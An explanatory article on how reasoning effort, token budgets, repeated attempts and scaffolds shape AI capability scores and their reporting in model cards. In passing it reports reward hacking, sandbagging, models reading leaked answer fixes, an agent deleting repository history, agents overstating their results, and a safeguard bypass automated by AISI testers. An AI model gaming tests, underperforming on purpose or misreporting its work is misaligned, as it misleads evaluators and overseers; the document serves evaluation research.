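# Reasoning, tools and scaffolding in AI capability tests, and their reporting in model cards

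## What a capability score depends on and what it can show

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. For a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, the test may consist of virology questions, programming tasks, or a mock company network that the model has to break into. Developers use the scores to advertise their models. Developers and the UK government also use them to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

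A capability score describes a model in one particular set-up. A model that scores 40% in one set-up might score 70% in another. The set-up mattered less a few years ago. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated a model as a chatbot. The tester asked a question, the model answered, and someone judged the answer. Current models run programs, keep notes and recover from their own mistakes over long tasks, and how well they do this depends heavily on the set-up the tester provides.

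Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give on a test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, calls it part science and part craft. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

### Model cards

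The public usually sees these scores in a model card, the document a developer publishes about a model and its tests. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one or two pages. They were concerned that commercial systems, especially face recognition, made systematic errors on some groups of people, such as darker-skinned women, and that these errors were discovered only once the systems were in use. Their card therefore centred on a breakdown of performance by group. It had nine sections, running from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. One of their two sample cards showed that many of the older men a smile detector labelled as smiling were not. The other showed that the first version of a classifier of toxic comments did badly on text containing words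 such as "gay" and "lesbian".

Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to report, under "factors", how performance varied with instruments and surroundings as well as across groups of people. A face detector, for example, may do worse with a different lens or in dim light. Reasoning settings and tools similarly affect a language model's results, but they can change them far more than a lens or lighting changes a face detector's.

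Model cards have since grown longer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued a card for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 that ran to 232 pages, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports several named hacking tests, cites outside testing by the nonprofit METR, and gives its own verdict on the risk of catastrophic harm. Developers also call these documents system cards, safety cards or model reports, and "model card" covers all of them here. A card is still only as reliable as the people who write it, a weakness that Mitchell and colleagues admitted at the start.

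### The elicitation condition

The elicitation condition is the full set of settings under which a tester obtains a score. It has seven parts.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Whether the model writes a reasoning trace (also called chain of thought), the text it produces while working towards an answer, and how long it goes on; developers often offer a setting for this, called reasoning effort | A tester runs the same chemistry quiz once at low effort and once at high effort. |
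| Tools | The external programs the model may call, such as a code interpreter or a command line | The model may run Python to check its arithmetic. |
| Internet access | Whether the model can reach live websites during the test | The model can look up a software manual, and perhaps the answer key too. |
| Scaffold | The software around the model that prompts it, passes it tool results, manages its memory and retries failures; many sources call it a harness | When the record of a long task outgrows what the model can read at once, the scaffold replaces the early part with a summary. |
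| Budget | The limit on tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), turns, attempts, time or money | The model gets five attempts at each task and a million tokens per attempt. |
| Prompts | The instructions and worked examples the model receives | The prompt tells the model to sketch two plans before it picks one. |
| Active safeguards | The filters, monitors and trained refusals that stay switched on during the test | A filter blocks a third of the answers in a virology test, and the tester marks each of them wrong. |

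One phrase in a model card can change what a score means. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, and six days later corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". A reader of the original wording would have thought the model achieved its result within a fixed token limit.

Some notation makes the consequences easier to follow. Let S(m, t, e) be the score of model m on test t under elicitation condition e. S here means the true score: the average the model would reach over very many runs, counting only successes by the route the test intends. Then the capability of the model within a budget B is the best score that any affordable condition would produce:

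C(m, t, B) = the maximum of S(m, t, e) over all conditions e affordable within B.

B can be a sum of money, a number of tokens or a length of time, and it has to cover everything, including the labour of building a good scaffold. The conditions available to a person also depend on their access to the model. Someone who has downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can remove its safeguards, but someone who can use the model only through the developer's website may not be able to run it without them.

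### Why a measured score is a lower bound

A tester tries one condition, or perhaps a dozen, out of the enormous number that budget B allows. The capability C(m, t, B) is the maximum true score over all the conditions within that budget, so S(m, t, e) ≤ C(m, t, B) for each such condition e. The true score under any one set-up is therefore a lower bound on the capability. A larger B adds conditions and removes none, so C either rises or stays level. This holds even for a model that does worse when it reasons for too long, since a user with a large budget need not spend all of it.

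The tester never sees S itself, however, only a measured score, which can land above S for several reasons.

Chance is the most common reason a measured score differs from the true one. On a test of 25 independent tasks, a model with a true score of 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so it could easily score 60%. Reporting the best of ten set-ups makes this worse, because part of the best set-up's lead is probably luck. Running that set-up again on new tasks removes this bias.

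A model can also raise its score by cheating. Evaluators call this reward hacking: the model earns credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. According to OpenAI, a first pass of METR's test of GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers discounted the successes that came from reward hacking.

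Leaked answers inflate scores too, whether they were in the training data or on a web page the model could open. The effect is sometimes small. Anthropic found 11 problems that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved by unintended means on BrowseComp, a web-research test, and ran them again with the leaks blocked. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Other faults lower the measured score. The model may refuse a task, a file the task needs may be missing, or the model may underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. The score is then still a true lower bound on the model's capability, but a looser one. Only errors that inflate the score can make that bound false, so a score is valid as a lower bound once the tester has checked for them.

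### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

Suppose a developer has decided that a score of T or more on some test would call for extra protection. If the valid score is at or above T, then C is too, which settles the question for the tasks on the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) caution in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success on a controlled test is not conclusive about real tasks, which do not come from a standard set. Performance on those may be lower or much higher.

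A score below T does not by itself show that C is below T. The difference between C and S is the elicitation gap. A claim that a model lacks a capability because it scored low, or a rule-out claim, holds only if the score plus the gap is still below T, but nobody observes the gap. When a test set-up leaves a large gap, the result is called under-elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities to 71% after other researchers built a new scaffold for it. If T had been 60%, the earlier result would have seemed to support a rule-out claim by a wide margin, but the claim would have been false.

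Ruling out a capability therefore takes more evidence than ruling one in, because the evaluator has to show that elicitation was adequate as well as that the score is valid. Barnett and Thiergart's earlier paper *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists adequate elicitation among the assumptions that evaluators should state and defend openly. It also lists the assumption that the test measures something the harmful act requires. If someone could do the harm without the tested skill, a low score is not reassuring, however hard the tester tried to elicit that skill.

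Evaluators can meet this burden by working hard on elicitation, which shrinks the gap, or by pointing to a wide margin. Margin arguments often rest on an easy test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) sketch an example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The evaluators in the example declare beforehand that a score under 60% will rule out expert-level laboratory troubleshooting, because science undergraduates reach 60% and the multiple-choice questions are surely easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence of danger and would call for more testing. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a low score could also mean that the model wasn't trying or that a filter blocked many of its answers. McCaslin and colleagues also complain that readers of model cards often can't tell a weak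 model from weak elicitation.

Anthropic has used the margin argument. In the LessWrong discussion *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, about the company's safety policy, a member of one of its safety teams clarified an official statement that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, writing that "there was significant under-elicitation but the distance to the thresholds was large enough". This argument is reasonable while models are weak, but it stops holding as they improve. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that by February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and that the company expected clear rule-outs at the next threshold to become difficult or impossible.

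Some people conclude that tests cannot rule out dangerous capabilities. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at Mila in Montreal, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has brought out the most a model can do. The most promising reply comes from a participant in the LessWrong thread *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, who accepts uncertainty and proposes estimating a probability distribution for how far a well-motivated actor with, say, $1 million could push a given model over the next four years. The model would be treated differently if the 95% upper bound crossed the threshold. This seems right in principle, but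 it requires a long record of how much later elicitation has improved older models' performance. Jumps like the one from 5% to 71% also suggest that the distribution has a fat upper tail.

### Three kinds of claim

How much the set-up matters depends on what the tester wants to claim. OpenAI's May 2026 post for the outside organisations that test its models distinguishes three kinds of claim.

A claim of capability under strong elicitation means that the system can do tasks of a given type when the set-up draws out its best performance. Testing that claim requires the strongest combination of scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, OpenAI wants the tester to report it as a lower-bound estimate.

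A controlled comparison is used to support the claim that one system beats another under shared conditions. The tester holds tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and uses either one scaffold for all systems or a small standard set chosen in advance. OpenAI cites METR's time-horizon series as a good example. The series estimates the longest task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. METR applies the same tasks and a few reusable scaffolds to every model in a batch. When it moved to new testing software, it announced the change and tested models again.

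To show that a system's safeguards are robust against a certain kind of attacker, testers must try the strongest credible attack that such an attacker could mount within a defined budget. When AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5, they found a way past its safeguards and then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a scaffold that repeated the attack automatically across a long interaction. A tester who only typed clever prompts would have seen a weaker attack. Robustness means that the maximum success over all attacks within the budget stays low, so claiming it requires the same standard of proof as a rule-out.

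The scheme is useful, but OpenAI has an interest in it. OpenAI proposes Codex as the minimum set-up for testing its own models, which makes sense because its customers use Codex. It also suggests the command-line version as a possible shared scaffold for comparing coding agents from different companies. That scaffold may suit OpenAI's models best, and the post contains no evidence either way.

A fixed set-up can give a fair comparison between models but underestimate what they can do. In an invented example, two models, Alder and Birch, attempt 100 long programming tasks in the same simple scaffold, which discards the oldest text when the record gets too long. Alder solves 40 tasks and Birch 30. "Alder beats Birch under this set-up" is a fair statement that anyone can check. The tester then gives both models, at the same cost, a scaffold that summarises old text instead of discarding it.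 Alder rises to 45 and Birch, which is good at working from its own summaries, rises to 70. If the danger threshold was 60, a reader who took the original scores as ceilings would have wrongly concluded that neither model could reach it. OpenAI reports an effect of this kind for GPT-5.5, which does better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises when the scaffold condenses earlier context.

The ranking also reversed. A controlled comparison shows only how two models compare under one condition, so it can't establish that Alder is the more capable model in general.

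### How strong elicitation should be

Everyone who tests for dangerous capabilities has to choose a B, and opinions differ on whose budget it should be. Some want to match the strongest credible user or attacker. METR (2024) gives the basic reasons. Someone who steals the weights, or anyone if the developer publishes them, can retrain the model to bring out the abilities they want. Even when the weights are secure, many people will try many approaches on a widely used product, and it is hard to predict the most that clever prompting and tools will achieve. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to tweak a model so that it fails the specific test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

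Barnett and Thiergart go further and require evaluators to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can meet this requirement when they have something attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose that advantage once the weights leak.

On paper, companies mostly agree with this camp. Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve developers and quotes OpenAI's aim of approximating "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors" and Meta's of modelling "competent, incentivized adversaries". Under Microsoft's policy, evaluators extrapolate from their own resources to those available to the relevant actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that policy 75% for matching its elicitation to attackers' efforts, and withheld the rest partly because the policy does not specify the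 attackers' resources.

Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred better reflect what an attacker can sustain. The choice can greatly change the result. A model that solves a task in 2% of independent attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and about an 87% chance in a hundred. Few policies put a figure on the attacker's resources. The small developer Magic did, describing a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others refer to "terrorists" or "well-resourced" actors, so testers have to guess what resources to assume.

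The argument for testing a model under ordinary use is that it shows what most people will get from the model. A company choosing a coding assistant has little use for a score that took a specialist team weeks of scaffold-building. The argument also has some force for dangerous capabilities because, as AISI notes, malicious actors vary in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that one model can pose very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert and a state programme. A result that depends on an elaborate set-up may be irrelevant to a novice who could never build it. Strong elicitation also takes a lot of resources. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts weak elicitation for models far from any danger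 threshold, provided the developer is doing full elicitation by the time a model reaches one.

One objection is that unlimited budgets overstate risk. If a model needs $1 million of computing to do what a hired criminal would do for $20,000, an attacker gains nothing by using it. OpenAI argues for strong elicitation but concedes that too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that, as long as AI systems do not far exceed human abilities, sophisticated actors may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend heavily on eliciting a model's capabilities.

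C(m, t, B) at B = $1 million is a true statement about the model, and it becomes alarmist only when someone leaves out the budget. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. If each attempt costs $50 and 2% succeed, a success costs $2,500 on average, which is cheap for a criminal gang, so the low success rate alone would be misleading. This calculation assumes that the attacker can tell which attempt worked, which is usually easy in hacking but much harder in biology. Testing beyond today's plausible budgets is also useful because AISI thinks that what a model can do under heavy elicitation now may indicate what later models will do. In addition, a developer who publishes weights cannot take them back when the expensive method becomes cheap.

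This reply seems to work for criminals and amateurs, where a tester can name a budget and defend it. It is weaker for states because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a government's best specialists may get more out of a model than any evaluator can, and their real abilities are secret, so nobody outside can say what B should be. It does not help at all with a model that pursues its own aims, since such a model might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

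## Setting reasoning effort, token budget and number of attempts

The reasoning and budget settings are the easiest part of the elicitation condition to change, and a tester often only has to edit one number. They control how long the model reasons before each answer, how long it works on a task, and how many times it attempts the task. Raising any of them uses more computation with the same model, and how much the score improves depends heavily on the task.

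### Why written reasoning raises scores

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so even a hard question gets only that amount if the model must answer in a single token. Each token of written reasoning adds more computation, which can use the results of earlier steps. For example, a model multiplying 47 by 36 can write down 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, and then only has to add the two numbers.

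*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) made the technique famous. With eight worked examples in the prompt, each with written-out reasoning, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on primary-school word problems rose from 18% to 57%. In ablations, which repeat a test with one condition changed, the gain disappeared when the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning before its answer, and when it gave its answer before its reasoning. Extra tokens alone were therefore not enough, and the model needed the intermediate results before it answered.

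*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) pooled results from more than 100 papers and added new tests of 14 models. Written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic puzzles. On a broad multiple-choice exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

Those results came mostly from prompting ordinary models. Developers now train models to reason at length without being asked, and offer an effort setting that runs from "none" or "low" up to "xhigh" or "max". These names aren't standardised, so two models at "high" may do very different amounts of reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of producing the levels. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in the prompt, Qwen3 enforces a limit by interrupting the reasoning, and during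 training, Kimi K3's developers penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget.

Many developers also hide the raw reasoning trace, although they charge for its tokens. An outside evaluator may then know how long a model reasoned but not whether the reasoning was productive. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given the outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research access to traces where they needed them to assess problems such as deception and sandbagging. Traces also help diagnose ordinary failures.

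### Comparing effort levels

More reasoning effort sometimes improves results a lot. On a harder variant of *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of episodes at low effort and 90% at higher effort. Each figure comes from only 20 episodes, but a rise from 2 successes to 18 is far too large to be chance. The model's token use hardly changed, and the extra reasoning led to fewer failed searches.

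The results in *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests models on operating a computer, were more mixed. Raising effort from low to high improved five of ten models and left four unchanged. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. The test stopped every attempt after 20 steps, and Flash used up its steps in repetitive loops of reasoning, hitting the cap in 92% of its failed rounds. The low score at high effort was therefore partly due to the step cap, and lifting it might shrink or eliminate the drop.

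*CLASHarness* also shows why a tester should vary effort within one model. More effort helped half of the ten models when the testers changed it directly. Across the models, however, those that reasoned more per round tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.7. This correlation doesn't show that reasoning lowers scores, because weak models may reason for longer when they are struggling.

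In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues tested four older models at two reasoning settings each. They ran Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 with reasoning off and at high effort, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. More reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. That count may include ties, so it doesn't show that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most cases. Still, testers can't assume that the highest setting is the best one.

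Sun and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight models from 2026. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, gaining five and losing eight. This is weak evidence that the extra effort hurt performance, because each task ran only once per level. If each of those 13 tasks were equally likely to be gained or lost, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur about 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and when they ran another coding test four times, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict.

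Some individual losses at higher effort have an identifiable cause. In a Terminal-Bench task that involved cleaning up a software repository, GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort but also rewrote the repository's history, deleting a record the scorer required. Its lower-effort attempt passed. Sun and colleagues found that models checked their work more at higher effort, both on tasks they solved at both effort levels and on tasks they failed at both.

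Higher effort can also inflate a score. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on fixing real software, the project history sometimes contains the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model's xhigh score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. When a test exposes its answers, comparing effort levels may therefore measure how persistently a model looks for them.

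The cost of extra effort is easier to establish than the benefit. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and running it with reasoning off cost more than four times as much. A tight cap on turns would have made the model look worse without reasoning than it was.

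In some kinds of work, effort seems to change resource use more than quality. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) reports 140 runs in which coding agents built models on their own. Effort had its clearest effect on resource use, and its relation to quality depended on how the testers measured quality. A tester who reports only one metric could easily pick the one that effort affects most or least.

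### Raising the token budget

Effort mostly controls how much a model reasons at each step, while the total token budget determines how long it can keep working. The best-known result on token budgets comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in a long chain of steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 milestones and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. As OpenAI reports the result, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at 100 million.

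"Up to" means that 59% was the largest gain, not the typical one. OpenAI doesn't say whether the figure is relative or in percentage points. A relative gain of 59% would mean completing about 16 steps instead of 10. There is also less evidence for larger token budgets. In AISI's published results for the range, the scores for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were each averaged over 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 runs up to 100 million.

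Later work supports the direction of the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models completed The Last Ones only with budgets of at least 30 million tokens, so a claim that they could not complete it, based on tests at 10 million, would have been false.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five other benchmarks. Every model had the same simple scaffold, a large budget and repeated chances to submit an answer. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget exceeded what testers usually allow. It also compares one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that share the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeds.

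| Benchmark | Usual budget and largest tested, in tokens | Gain beyond the usual budget, in points | One long attempt and ten shorter ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5%; 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7%; 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7%; 72.0% |
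| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3%; 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1%; 78.4% |

The two largest gains have margins of error of more than 10 points either way, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. The usual budgets for the software tests were already large, so the small gains there don't mean that tokens are unimportant. According to AISI, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those tests by about 25%.

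AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. HealthBench offers little such feedback, and every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. The high HealthBench score with ten attempts counts only the best answer, which would help a patient only if someone could tell which answer that was. McFadyen and colleagues also note that weak gains may be due to their scaffold rather than the task, so the HealthBench result doesn't prove that more computation is useless in medicine.

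The right budget also depends on the length of the task. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled person would need. Tasks that take people longer generally required more tokens, although individual tasks varied a lot. AISI's rough rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A single cap for a whole test suite therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

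A low token cap can also hide progress between models. AISI estimated that the best recent models had a time horizon on hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

A small budget is still useful for controlled comparisons. AISI says that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. The cap keeps older and newer models on the same scale, but capped results are not suited to supporting claims that a model lacks a capability.

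### Fixed budgets and open-ended attempts

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how much results can differ between a fixed protocol and a more open-ended search. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, chose 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. In the official test, five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none.

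Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems. It solved two of them every time, in six attempts and four attempts respectively, and never for more than $300. It solved another in two attempts out of four, for $405 and $1,384. It solved each of the last two once in three attempts, for $363 and $617. Every solution to the last three problems cost more than the official limit, so those solutions required a larger budget. The effect of budget can't be separated from that of extra attempts or altered set-ups, because Epoch changed all three.

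All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official test. The official score of 3% and the count of five are both accurate, but only the score is comparable between models. The other four models' zeros can't be fairly compared with Astra's five because those models were never tested in the same open-ended way.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the test, Adamczewski and Bloom disclose a mistake that shows how hard it can be to hold a budget fixed. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so they metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. They corrected the score by throwing out a solution that had cost $405, but they couldn't correct Astra's pacing, because the tool that showed it how much money remained also used the wrong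 prices. Astra might have worked differently with an accurate $300 budget.

Results on this benchmark also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's web page for it, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Most of these 17 problems were not solved under the September protocol, though the count doesn't show how Astra would have done with more money.

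### Calculating the chance of success in several attempts

Testers usually describe repeated attempts with a number called pass@k. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post by AISI researchers, defines it as the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in k separate attempts. Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

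pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 5%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a sample. Chen and colleagues (2021) gave the standard method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Run n attempts, where n is at least k, and let c be the number that succeed. Write choose(a, b) for the number of ways to pick b things out of a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The estimate is

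1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k).

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Each group consists of k independent attempts, so it has probability (1 − p)^k of containing no success, and the expected value of the share is also (1 − p)^k. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average, no matter how few attempts beyond k the tester runs.

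Putting the observed success rate c/n into the first formula instead gives an answer that is too low on average, because (1 − p)^k curves upwards, so errors in p don't cancel out. With one success in 20 attempts, the shortcut gives a pass@5 of 22.6%, while the unbiased estimate is 25%.

Testers have to do the calculation for each task and then average the results, because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a model might succeed in 5% of attempts on a test overall. If every task has a 5% chance of being solved on each attempt, 20 attempts should solve 64% of the tasks. If half the tasks have a 10% chance and the other half have none, 20 attempts should solve 88% of the first half, or 44% of all tasks. With 100 attempts, the model would solve almost all the tasks in the first case but still only 50% in the second. The average success rate is the same, so a tester can't use it to predict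 what more attempts will achieve.

The Erdős problems look more like the second case. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, which would be extremely unlikely if every problem had a 3% chance of being solved, the share it solved in the official test. Another 56 problems remained unsolved after 172 attempts in total, about three per problem. If those attempts were independent, their average chance of success was probably below 2%. We can't infer much about any particular problem from this average, because even a problem with a 50% chance of being solved would remain unsolved after three attempts one time in eight.

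Averages can mislead about cost too. At $4 an attempt and a 5% success rate, one success costs $80 on average, but someone who spends $80 on 20 attempts still has a 36% chance of getting no successes. In the test where half the tasks are impossible, the average is again $80 per success, although a success costs an average of $40 on the solvable tasks and is unattainable at any cost on the rest. A report on a dangerous capability should give the cost for individual tasks where it can, especially for the tasks that matter most.

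### Choosing one answer from many

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so a model given 20 attempts can get 19 wrong and still pass. This measure suits hacking and Lean proofs, where a right answer is easy to recognise, better than it suits laboratory work.

In best-of-n, the model produces n answers, a selector picks one, and the tester scores only that answer. The selector may be a person, a program or another model. The best-of-n score can't exceed pass@n, and it falls below pass@n whenever the selector picks a wrong answer when a correct one is available. A majority vote takes the most common final answer, so it doesn't need a judge of quality, but it works only if answers can match, as numbers or short phrases do.

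These measures can give very different results from the same attempts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Its pass@25 is above 99.9%. A majority vote over the 25 attempts will usually pick that 45% answer, and more attempts make this more likely. Best-of-25 could be almost anywhere between zero and pass@25, depending on the selector.

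Guessing also inflates pass@k on multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing gets at least one correct answer 68% of the time in four attempts and 94% of the time in ten. Sun and colleagues count a question on GPQA, a graduate-level science test that normally has four options, as solved if any of four attempts is right, so their measure is weak evidence that a model knows the answer. McFadyen and colleagues avoided this problem on Humanity's Last Exam by removing its multiple-choice questions.

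Feedback can make one attempt work like many. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers within a single attempt and gave credit if any was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. When they counted only the first or last answer in the version without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. A tester who tells the model when it is right provides a perfect way to pick out the correct answer, which an ordinary user may not have.

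Asking the model to judge its own work may not be an adequate replacement. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* found that in runs aimed at optimising one of the metrics, Claude Code overestimated its results 83% of the time and Codex about half the time. Higher reasoning effort didn't seem to make either agent's estimates more realistic.

The same issue affects a money-saving method that Sun and colleagues recommend, which starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if an outside check finds a failure. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. This is good advice for a user with a reliable checker, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of effort, because it compares up to two attempts with one. Two attempts at the highest effort might have done at least as well.

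### Which settings to run and how to report them

To support a claim about capability under strong elicitation, the tester should normally run the highest effort level and at least one level below it on a pilot set. If the score drops at the highest level, that is a reason to check for loops, time limits or a cap on steps before accepting the lower score. The main run can then use the better level on new tasks. Small differences don't justify choosing between levels. On 89 tasks with a success rate around 83%, a single run has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is more than the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at high and xhigh effort.

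Testers comparing models should report tokens and cost alongside the name of the effort level, because developers may use the same name for different amounts of reasoning. The default level is the natural choice for a claim about ordinary use.

The budget should go up in multiples, for example by doubling, because another million tokens means little to a model that already has 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point at the current rate. They calculate the rate from the last doubling:

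g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2.

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, growth counts as weak if the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. This is useful for describing the curve but fragile as a rule for when to stop. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes among the 500 attempts make the curve count as still rising. On the 12 FrontierMath problems, one late success is enough. The tester should therefore give an uncertainty range for g and compare the likely further gain with the distance to any danger threshold. If the threshold is 70%, a slow rise is tolerable for a model that scores 20% but not for one that scores 66%.

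How failed attempts ended can also help show whether a larger budget would be useful. In the tests without feedback, 34% of attempts on Terminal-Bench ran out of tokens, which suggests that the budget was still limiting the model. On FrontierMath, 94% ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. More tokens would probably not help those attempts much unless the tester also changed the scaffold or started afresh. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would be large enough to show that a model has stopped reaching harder tasks.

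Testers may run out of money before scores level off. AISI reports that long runs on hacking challenges from the security company Irregular cost from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for some of the hardest, and a good estimate needs many tasks and several repeats. Testers can still publish the result, provided they don't present the score reached within their budget as the most the model can achieve. AISI is trying to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but still lists this as an open question, so a projected score shouldn't replace a measured one.

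This invented example reports a result on a 32-step cyber range: "With 100 million tokens per attempt, the model completed an average of 14 steps over five attempts, up from 11 at 50 million. Because the score was still rising at the largest budget tested, it is a lower bound and does not show that the model cannot complete the range."

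## Choosing tools and deciding on internet access

Tools let a model look up facts it never learned and check whether a program it has just written works, neither of which a larger token budget makes possible. A tool that reaches the internet also changes what the test measures, because the answers may be online. Testers should therefore decide on internet access separately from the choice of tools.

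### What each tool adds

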